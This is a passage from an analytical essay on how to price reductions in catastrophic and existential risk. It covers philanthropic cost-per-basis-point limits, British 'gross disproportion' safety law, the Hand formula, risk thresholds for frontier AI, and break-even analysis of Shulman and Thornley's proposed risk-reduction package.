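It would be sensible to treat AI developers this way too. Nobody can run a trial to test whether a measure prevents human extinction, so demanding one would be unfair. But a developer can measure how often its classifiers miss dangerous requests, and one that hasn't tried to deserves little leniency.

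### Dollars per basis point

Philanthropists who want to reduce existential risk have fixed budgets too. They often state their limits in dollars per basis point, meaning the cost of lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A $50 million grant that lowers the risk by 2 basis points costs $25 million per basis point.

Proposed limits vary enormously. The forecaster Nuño Sempere lists several in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), which he wrote for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before it was published. One person suggested $100 million to $1 billion based on gut feeling. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had a figure of $20 billion, and Sempere himself once proposed more than $70 billion. In their calculation for the US government, Shulman and Thornley value a reduction of 10 basis points in global catastrophe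 risk at $646 billion, or about $65 billion per basis point.

Sempere thinks people often use the large figures to answer the wrong question. He compares the choice to buying headphones. He estimates that good headphones are worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him because they improve his mental health and productivity. He would probably pay $6,000 if he had to, but he can buy excellent ones for less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake. Similarly, a basis point may be worth $20 billion, but a funder that can buy one for $10 million shouldn't spend $20 billion on it.

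This argument holds only while the cheaper option is still available. A buyer needs only one pair of headphones, but a funder wants to remove as many basis points of risk as it can. Once it has removed all those that cost $10 million each, it should move on to more expensive ones until it runs out of money or the price reaches what removing a basis point is worth.

### Sempere's three limits

Sempere's most ambitious limit is about $5.4 million per basis point, and he thinks funders should be eager to take anything cheaper. He divides his estimate of the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by his estimate of the total risk over roughly the next century (7% to 30%). For example, $9 billion divided by 1,800 basis points (18%) is $5 million. A funder that never paid more than this could remove the entire risk before its money ran out, so it has no reason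 to save the money for something better. The limit would triple if funding tripled.

Sempere suggests an upper limit of about $3 billion per basis point of risk removed. He bases it on the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat such as misaligned AI, with 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year. Taking roughly the geometric mean of each range, 32 million people would work for 16 years at $63,000 a year, for a total of about $32 trillion. If that lowered the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points would cost about $3 billion. Sempere considers anything more expensive grossly inefficient, because the same approach couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

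Sempere concedes that the ceiling doesn't strictly follow for a small donor, who may value the future more than governments do. The ceiling also conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley's package costs up to $400 billion for an assumed 10-basis-point reduction in risk, or up to $40 billion per basis point. They value the benefit at more than that, so the package passes their test, but it costs up to 13 times Sempere's ceiling. A government that accepts their valuation would have no reason to reject the package unless it could get the same reduction more cheaply or had a better use for the money.

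Between these two limits, Sempere uses technical AI safety research as a benchmark that other projects should beat. He assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked on AI safety for an average of 3 to 7 years, at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and that together they have lowered existential risk by 1 to 200 basis points. His model gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The top of that range is almost 700 times the bottom, whereas the highest published estimate of the NHS's cost per QALY is less than four times the lowest.

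Effectiveness is the least certain of the four inputs. Sempere thinks the reduction in risk is not completely insignificant but is definitely below 5%, and picks 2% as a reasonable upper bound. SoGive suspected that the research had reduced risk by more than he assumed, and that fewer people had worked on it for less time, which would lower the cost per basis point. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise the cost per basis point.

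With a range this wide, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. The median cost in Sempere's model is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $93.8 billion, because research that achieves almost nothing has an enormous cost per basis point. Suppose a $10 million grant is equally likely to remove 1 basis point or 0.001. It costs either $10 million or $10 billion per basis point, which averages about $5 billion. But the grant removes about half a basis point on average, so it costs only about $20 million per expected basis point removed.

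A funder who wants the largest expected reduction should therefore average the basis points bought per dollar. In Sempere's model this average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point, which is close to his most ambitious limit.

### The comparison with global health

Donors can also fund work on problems other than existential risk. In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year on AI safety. The world spent just over $100 million in 2024. A commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Jones values a life at $10 million, which is 2,000 times as much, so the same money could save far more people through global health, and with much greater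 certainty.

This objection doesn't rule out all spending on AI safety, even for someone who ignores future generations. If saving one life is worth $5,000, saving all 8 billion people now alive is worth $40 trillion, and removing 1 basis point of extinction risk is worth $4 billion. AI safety research costs less than that per basis point throughout Sempere's range, so it would beat global health if his guesses about effectiveness are roughly right. Shulman and Thornley's package would not beat global health, because it costs $40 billion per basis point.

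The commenter acknowledged that global health charities might save lives less cheaply as they grew. At $5,000 per life, $290 billion would save 58 million lives a year, close to the number of people who die worldwide each year. Charities would run out of ways to save a life for $5,000 long before they had spent that much. Returns to AI safety work would fall too, since a field that spent $100 million in 2024 could hardly use thousands of times as much equally well.

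Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who use the value of a statistical life and count their own citizens. Governments have different budgets and duties from donors. A donor who can give to any cause should take the $5,000 comparison seriously, because every dollar for AI safety could have gone to a health charity. But if a regulator doesn't require AI developers to test their models, the developers keep the money, and hardly any of it will go to global health. The regulator should compare the benefits of testing with what the developers and their customers would otherwise do with the money, and people's willingness to pay for safety is a reasonable guide. A public agency with a fixed budget for AI safety is much like the NHS, and should compare each measure with whatever else that budget could buy.

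## Limits on risk, and rules that require paying more than the benefit

Thresholds based on willingness to pay or opportunity cost limit what a measure may cost. A regulator can instead limit the risk, by setting a level that nobody may exceed, whatever the cost. The two kinds of limit can lead to opposite decisions about the same measure.

Suppose a regulator forbids factories to expose any neighbour to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. One factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to twice that risk, and could halve it for $5 million a year. This would save one life every ten years, which is worth $1 million a year at $10 million per life. The measure fails a cost-benefit test, but the factory must take it, find another way to meet the limit, or close. A second factory exposes a million people to a risk of 5 in 100,000 a year, and could lower it to 4 in 100,000 for $20 million a year. This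 would save ten lives a year, worth $100 million. The benefit is five times the cost, but the limit does not require the measure because the factory already complies.

Some regulators combine a risk limit, which protects people even when they are too few to justify the expense, with a cost test, which directs money to where it saves the most lives. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a UK nuclear plant may not normally expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and the regulator regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which involves a cost test that favours safety.

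### Gross disproportion in British law

The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and could refuse a measure only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, concludes that a company must sometimes pay more for a measure than the benefit is worth.

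How much more depends on a disproportion factor D, the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit. The basic rule then becomes

D × (p₀ − p₁) × V > C

D has no official formula. HSE reports rules of thumb that date from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will run for 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. In 2003 values, with £1,336,800 for each death, the total harm is about £37.1 million. The chance of an explosion over the plant's life is about 1 in 4,000, so removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283. Because so many people could die at once, HSE multiplies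 this by 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company may argue for a smaller factor but has to justify it.

The rules about which costs count also favour safety. A company may count its own costs, such as lost production, but not costs to the public. It also cannot argue that it is short of money, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes the same position. If legislators applied these rules to AI, a small start-up would face the same standard as a large developer, and patients' longer wait for a new drug would not count as a cost of delay.

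When several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk. Suppose the chemical company could remove 80% of the risk for £5,000 or all of it for £90,000. Both options pass, so on a literal reading of the guidance it must spend the £90,000. The additional £85,000 buys a benefit of only £1,857, a ratio of 46 to 1. To avoid this result, a regulator would have to apply the factor to each additional step as well as to the whole measure.

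Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects any measure that costs more than its benefit, while these rules can require it. The paper *ALARP* tries to resolve this conflict. HSE suggests that multiplying the estimated benefit by a factor partly makes up for imprecise estimates. This is a good argument if companies tend to underestimate benefits, which they have an incentive to do. If their errors are as likely to go one way as the other, the average estimate is already right, and multiplying it by 10 will waste money that could have prevented more harm elsewhere.

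### Who has to prove it

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant accused of doing too little must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Harold Walker, a minister, explained that defendants should already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). Companies also usually know more about their own plants than prosecutors do.

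This burden matters most when the evidence is weak. HSE expects a company that refuses a measure because of its cost to test how much its conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. If those inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, a cost slightly above the limit is not a convincing reason to refuse, unless the company has already used the extreme values. In the chemical plant example, a company that used central estimates would need to show a cost of more than about £280,000.

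For AI safety measures the uncertainty can be far larger. A measure might be worth anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, depending on how well it works. If a developer could refuse the measure only by showing that it cost more than 10 times the highest estimate, the developer would have to pay up to $100 billion. If a regulator had to show that the benefit exceeded the cost even on the lowest estimate, it could require the measure only if it cost less than $100 million. The first limit is 1,000 times the second, with the multiplier accounting for a factor of 10 and the burden of proof for a factor of 100.

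The $100 billion limit also double-counts uncertainty if the factor exists partly because estimates are imprecise. The drug industry accuses NICE's committees of double-counting in the opposite direction.

### The dispute over nuclear safety

Britain's government is now reconsidering the rule for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that regulators and companies have come to demand ever lower risks for negligible benefit. Companies often add a safety measure because they expect that to be easier than persuading the regulator it is unnecessary. During the assessment of one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

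The taskforce also criticises a target for the public's exposure to radiation. Regulators started from a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million and assumed that every millisievert adds 0.005 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose. This gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in the UK receives, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The assumption is very uncertain at such low doses, so a risk limit can look precise even when nobody can measure whether meeting it prevents any harm.

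The taskforce found the case law inconsistent and recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* cites Quantum v Baker, a Supreme Court case in which a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In March 2026 the UK government instead promised, in *Building our nuclear nation*, to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports a September assessment that found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

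### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a cost test without a disproportion factor. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

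B < P × L

The Hand formula is equivalent to the basic rule if P means the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring about. If P were the total probability of the accident, a precaution that hardly worked would seem as valuable as one that removed the risk. Under the formula, the chemical company would be negligent if it refused to spend £9,000 to eliminate the risk of an explosion, but not if it refused to spend £90,000.

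The burden of proof is also the reverse of the British one. The injured person normally has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and show that it would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A claim can fail the second requirement even when the precaution was well worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard would have lowered the probability of a disaster from 1% to 0.8%. Once the disaster has happened, there is only a 20% chance that the safeguard would have prevented it. Some courts relax the requirement in certain kinds of case, but in general it favours defendants who failed to take precautions that would have removed less than half of the risk.

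Legal scholars disagree about how well negligence law would work for AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argued in a 2024 RAND report that US developers face considerable liability if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued the same year that negligence law is not enough, because courts tend to ask whether a developer left out a specific precaution and may never consider whether it should have released a system that nobody knew how to make safe. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so the victim does not have to show that any precaution would have worked.

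Both kinds of liability also work less well for catastrophes, because a developer can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. A company with $100 billion that risks causing $10 trillion of harm has a financial reason to count only 1% of the loss. If humans went extinct, no lawsuit would be possible. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens.

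### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies and regulators decide in advance how much risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is too much. One such risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Most developers have instead used capability thresholds, under which they must add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

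Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they only roughly predict harm, so two capability thresholds that look equally strict may allow very different probabilities of death. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds would let developers compare dangers in the same units and spend their safety budgets more consistently. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

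The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company that may release a model only if the estimate is low also has a strong reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want developers to use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and to inform release decisions but not to determine them. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that separate experts judge each step towards a harm so that no single assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much the model helps the attacker release it.

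Regulators in other industries have mostly copied their risk limits from one another. The limits for large accidents vary widely. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis because no other industry's benefits are comparable to AI's. Shipping regulators have estimated benefits from company revenues, but this method would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

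A regulator can set a looser limit on risk where reducing the risk is expensive, or keep the limit fixed and use cost only to decide how far below it a developer must go. British nuclear regulation roughly follows the second approach. A limit must also specify the period it covers, such as a year. Gan proposes a monthly ceiling on catastrophe risk, combined with a deadline.

Under a fixed limit, a safeguard must remove enough risk to meet the limit. Suppose that a model would create a 1% risk of some disaster, that the limit is 0.1%, and that a safeguard removes between 50% and 99% of the risk. The remaining risk is between 0.01% and 0.5%. On this evidence, the developer cannot release the model if it must show that the risk is within the limit, but it can if the regulator must show that the risk exceeds the limit.

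### How small a chance of global catastrophe

Scientists have occasionally had to decide what probability of destroying the world they would accept. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

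*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) argues for much stricter limits. It responds to physicists who had used astronomical observations to show that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and who called this bound safe. With a world population of 6 billion, the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thinks nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public.

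The bound was only an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk equals the bound. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to run the experiment.

Kent derives an acceptable level of risk from British guidelines on radioactive waste, which he reads as ruling out any risk of killing about five people that exceeds 1 in a million a year. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger than that group, so allowing the same number of expected deaths limits the risk of extinction to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a quadrillion. He then supposes that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living 100 years. Extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times as many as it would end, so counting them lowers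 the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. The Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills 10 × N people is a probability of 10⁻⁵/N² per year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The formula is meant for far smaller accidents than human extinction, but if it is extended to 8 billion deaths, it gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year, without counting any future lives.

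Cost-benefit analysis can allow a much higher risk. In Posner's calculation, the collider's benefits exceeded its other costs by $400 million. At the $5 million per life that Johnson preferred, this would justify 80 expected deaths, or a yearly risk of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ for ten years. That is more than a million times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Kent accepts that benefits might justify a looser limit, especially since basic research could lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But he says the public had heard only that the risk was negligible, which is a different claim from saying that the benefits justify it.

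Kent is right that a small probability of killing everyone is not automatically negligible. His numerical limits are less convincing. Society may demand very low risks from waste sites partly because engineers can achieve them at a reasonable cost. Jones's starting value for AI risk, 1% over a decade, is about 0.1% a year, which is a trillion times Kent's limit. No AI developer could come close to proving that it met Kent's limit, so the limit would amount to a ban. The case for a looser limit has to rest on AI's benefits, which could include saving far more lives than anyone expected a particle accelerator to save.

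Others have argued that a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent rejects this too, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

### What developers and the EU accept

Developers make a similar comparison with the risks their competitors create. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another company released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it wanted the whole industry to take. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the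 least careful would set the pace of AI development.

This argument is mainly about effectiveness. A pause costs a company just as much when its competitors carry on, but it removes less of the world's risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, measuring its own risk against what it expects from reckless competitors, all of them may behave recklessly.

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. It does not specify what probability would be low enough, and neither does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. The criteria are based mainly on what the developers' models can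 do, and must include a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail.

The code has no equivalent of the disproportion factor, although under the EU's AI Act, measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk. In principle, the safety margin makes the developer bear the uncertainty about whether its safeguards work, but a developer that can choose its own criteria can make them loose enough to offset the margin. This is a good reason to let regulators set the level, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

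## How well a measure must work to be worth its cost

Cost tests and risk limits both require an estimate of how much a measure would reduce risk. If nobody has a good estimate, an analyst can instead calculate the break-even effectiveness, which is the measure's cost divided by the value of avoiding the harm (C / V). If a measure costs $4 billion and the harm would cost $10 trillion, the measure must lower the probability of the harm by at least 0.04 percentage points. Jones uses this kind of condition to work out when a society should spend nothing on AI risk.

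Judging whether a measure's effect exceeds the break-even value is often easier than estimating the effect. One expert might think the $4 billion measure removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, and another might think it removes 3 points. They disagree by a factor of 30, but both should want to buy it because both estimates are above the break-even value of 0.04 points.

### Body scanners and border documents

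US homeland-security agencies use break-even analysis because they rarely know how many attacks a measure prevents. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that security rules mostly did not get the analysis that transport and environmental rules routinely receive, partly because analysts knew so little about the probabilities and consequences of attacks. As recently as January 2025, the Coast Guard issued a rule on cybersecurity in shipping and ports without being able to put a money value on its benefits, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The rule costs about $138.7 million a year, so to break even it would have to prevent about $1.4 billion of losses every ten years.

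Airport body scanners, which can find non-metallic explosives that metal detectors miss, cost about $204.6 million a year, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). The agency compared this cost with the direct losses from a successful attack and found that the scanners would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. Those figures imply a loss of $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. They exclude indirect losses, such as damage to the wider economy, so the scanners might be worth their cost even if they prevented attacks less often. Deterring an attack also counts as much as detecting one, so counting the explosives found at checkpoints can't measure the scanners' effectiveness.

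Break-even effectiveness can also be expressed as a share of the existing risk. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a proposal to require passports or similar documents at US land borders. They divided the rule's yearly cost, about $360 million, by the yearly loss expected from terrorism without it. Using an insurance-industry model, they estimated that loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on how deaths and injuries were valued, so the rule would have to remove between 7% and 13% of the risk to break even. If the required share had been above 100%, the rule could not have been worth its cost however well it worked.

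LaTourrette and Willis also did the calculation for a single type of attack. At a cost of $425 million a year, the rule would break even if it prevented one nuclear detonation every 100 years, using the model's average loss of $42 billion. With the model's highest loss, $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. The rule can prevent one detonation a century only if terrorists would otherwise succeed at least that often, so this may not be easier than removing 7% of all terrorism risk. A break-even rate is of little use without an estimate of how often the harm would happen anyway.

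### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley expect their package to cost less than $400 billion. They estimate that it would save 181,500 American lives, worth $646 billion, if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

The cost estimate is higher than the sum of the items Shulman and Thornley list, which is only $319.6 billion. Counting only the benefit to Americans who are already alive would still include about 80% of the years of life saved, worth about $517 billion.

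The $646 billion figure depends on using willingness to pay. As a check, Shulman and Thornley value the same reduction at $100,000 per QALY and get $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000 per QALY, a limit that US health researchers often cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and dates from the mid-1990s. That reply is fair for a government deciding how much to spend in total, but not for a ministry with a fixed budget.

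Shulman and Thornley's figures also yield a break-even effectiveness, although the calculation is not theirs. If 0.1 percentage points are worth $646 billion, a package that costs $400 billion has to remove about 0.06 points. The same method gives a value for each part of the package:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Break-even effectiveness (percentage points) | Worlds in which it must prevent a catastrophe |
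|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the 2023 US budget request | $176.4 billion | 0.027 | 1 in 3,700 |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion | 0.019 | 1 in 5,300 |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.0015 | 1 in 65,000 |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 0.0015 | 1 in 65,000 |
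| Everything, as listed | $319.6 billion | 0.049 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Everything, rounded up | $400 billion | 0.062 | 1 in 1,600 |

The AI part would pay for research into how to make powerful systems do what people intend and how neural networks work, and for work on policies and institutions. Shulman and Thornley take their estimate of AI risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it at 10% over the next century, or about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. On that estimate, $10 billion of AI work has to remove only about 0.15% of the risk from AI. If the risk this decade were 100 times smaller, the same work would have to remove about 15% of it.

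### One world in a thousand

The weakest premise in the argument is that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. Shulman and Thornley add Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a total risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. If that is right, a catastrophe happens this decade in 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to remove about 5% of the risk to prevent one of them. A 5% reduction sounds modest for a programme of this size, especially since it could come from reducing any of the three dangers.

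Better evidence supports the pandemic measures, because the argument for them relies on the observed frequency of pandemics rather than on imagined worlds. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly probability of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures in the table cost about $30 billion a year, so they could be worth funding even if they never prevented a global catastrophe. This argument covers about $300 billion of the $320 billion.

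None of that helps with the AI part, because there is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate what $10 billion of research would prevent.

Picturing a large set of worlds is a way of stating a probability, and it also adds no evidence about how many of those worlds the package would save. People are poor judges of probabilities this small. The package is worth its cost if it prevents a catastrophe in one world in 1,000 but not if it does so in one in 2,000, and anyone's intuition is unlikely to distinguish between the two. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points, or one world in 200, would leave more room for error, but it rests on the same kind of judgement.

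The starting risk could also be lower than they assume. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and engineered pandemics may be more than ten years away. If the risk this decade were 0.185% instead of 1.85%, the package would have to eliminate a third of that risk to break even.

Other considerations lower the estimate of the package's effect. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about what their nuclear measures would do. If a measure prevents a catastrophe in two scenarios and causes one in a third, it should be credited with preventing only one. Measures against the same danger can also reduce one another's effect. In Shulman and Thornley's illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve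 the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25. Adding up separate estimates for each measure will therefore overstate the package's effect.

One world in 1,000 is still a believable figure for the whole package, mainly because of the biological measures. The AI measures need a much smaller effect to be worth their cost, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate that effect separately, so their argument doesn't show how far it exceeds the minimum needed.

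### Reading robustness from the margin

The further an estimate is above the break-even value, the more wrong it can be without changing the decision. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of 0.1 percentage points is about 1.6 times the break-even value of 0.062. If everything else stayed the same, the package would just break even if the effect were 38% smaller, the cost rose to $646 billion, or the value of a statistical life fell to about $4.3 million.

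Testing one input at a time can make a decision look more robust than it is, because several inputs may be wrong together:

| Change | Effect of the package (points) | Break-even effectiveness (points) | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.062 | Yes |
| Effect 25% smaller | 0.075 | 0.062 | Yes |
| Cost 25% higher | 0.100 | 0.077 | Yes |
| Both | 0.075 | 0.077 | No |

The errors multiply, so an estimated effect that is too high by a factor of 1.33 and an estimated cost that is too low by a factor of 1.25 give a combined error of 1.67, which is more than the margin of 1.6. With three inputs, an error of 18% in each would be enough to exceed the margin.

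The margin is this narrow partly because Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. With an effect of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The package would then still be worth its cost after a large error in any one input, or moderate errors in all of them. Someone who doubts the package therefore needs to argue that the errors mostly make it look better than it is, not just that the inputs are uncertain.

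For the border-document rule, different ways of valuing deaths and injuries gave break-even values from 7% to 17% at the insurance model's standard level of terrorism risk. When LaTourrette and Willis also allowed the risk to be half or twice that level, the range widened to between 3.5% and 35%. A regulator who was confident that the rule would remove 10% of terrorism risk could approve it under some of these assumptions but not others.

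An analyst can also compare a break-even value with forecasts. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked how dangerous new biotechnology would have to be before faster scientific progress did more harm than good. Leaving aside the collapse of civilisation, the break-even point was about 0.15% of the population dying each year because of it, or around 12 million people today. Clancy compared this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Their forecasts were well below 0.15%, so on this question the case for faster science is robust.

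It stops being robust once extinction is included. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. With the experts' figures, one version of his model counts against faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, while with the superforecasters' figures the future would have to be worth vastly more. Break-even analysis cannot settle the decision here, but it does show that the decision depends on whose extinction forecasts to trust.

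### Threshold analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have developed a more formal version of this test. Doctors often have to choose among treatments that no single trial has compared. If some trials compare A with B and others compare B with C, a network meta-analysis combines them to estimate how all three compare, including A with C. Some of the trials may be biased, and researchers often cannot tell by how much.

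In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and Dias (2016) ask how large the bias would have to be to change the recommendation, and which treatment they would then recommend. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2018) calculate the smallest change in the data that would alter the decision. Their method does not require an estimate of the actual bias.

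Suppose three treatments cost the same. Compared with usual care, A prevents 12 deaths per 1,000 patients, B prevents 9 and C prevents 4. Doctors should recommend A, but switch to B if the evidence overstates A's benefit by more than 3 deaths per 1,000. For C to become the best choice, the evidence would have to understate its benefit by more than 8. The trials of C might be much worse than the others, but checking the trials of A and B is still more useful, because smaller errors in those trials would change the recommendation.

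The threshold for a single trial also depends on its weight. If a trial contributes a quarter of the weight in the estimate for A, its result would have to be too high by more than 12 deaths per 1,000 for the correction to lower A's estimate by more than 3 and change the recommendation. A modest bias in a large trial might therefore reverse a decision that a severe bias in a small trial could leave unchanged.

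A funder choosing among AI safety projects could do the same with experts' estimates. It might find that its preferred project stays ahead unless the experts have overstated the effect by a factor of five, and learn which project to fund if they have. Medical researchers can compare a threshold with the statistical uncertainty in the trials and with the biases found in similar trials. The funder has no such record of experts' errors about AI catastrophe, so it would not know how likely a fivefold error is.

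### When almost anything passes

LaTourrette and Willis warn that break-even analysis shows what a rule needs to achieve, not what it will achieve. This is a particular problem when the harm is enormous, because the break-even value can be so small that nobody could show that a measure falls short of it.

If each life is valued at $7 million, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $56 quadrillion, and a $1 million project is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of human extinction by at least 1 in 56 billion. A campaign to speed up a careful AI developer so that it stays ahead of reckless rivals might do that, and so might a campaign to slow the same developer down. If each campaign costs $1 million, its supporters can easily claim that it meets this threshold, but the two work against each other, so at most one can be a good idea.

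Including future generations makes this worse. With Johnson's figure of $3.87 septillion for the loss from extinction, the $1 million project is worth its cost even if it reduces the risk by only one in a billion billion. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising a large enough reward. The mugger can always promise enough to outweigh the victim's doubt that he will pay.

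This objection has much less force against Shulman and Thornley. They count only American lives and leave out future generations, so the AI part of their package has to lower the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. British regulators expect companies to take probabilities of that size seriously. In HSE's example, the chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. A government that ignored every probability below 1 in 10,000 would have to abandon much of its ordinary safety regulation.

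The two cases differ in the evidence behind the number. Engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion from records of how often valves and tanks fail, but nobody has such records for estimating a 1 in 65,000 chance that a research programme prevents an AI catastrophe. An equally small chance that the programme causes one would cancel the whole benefit.

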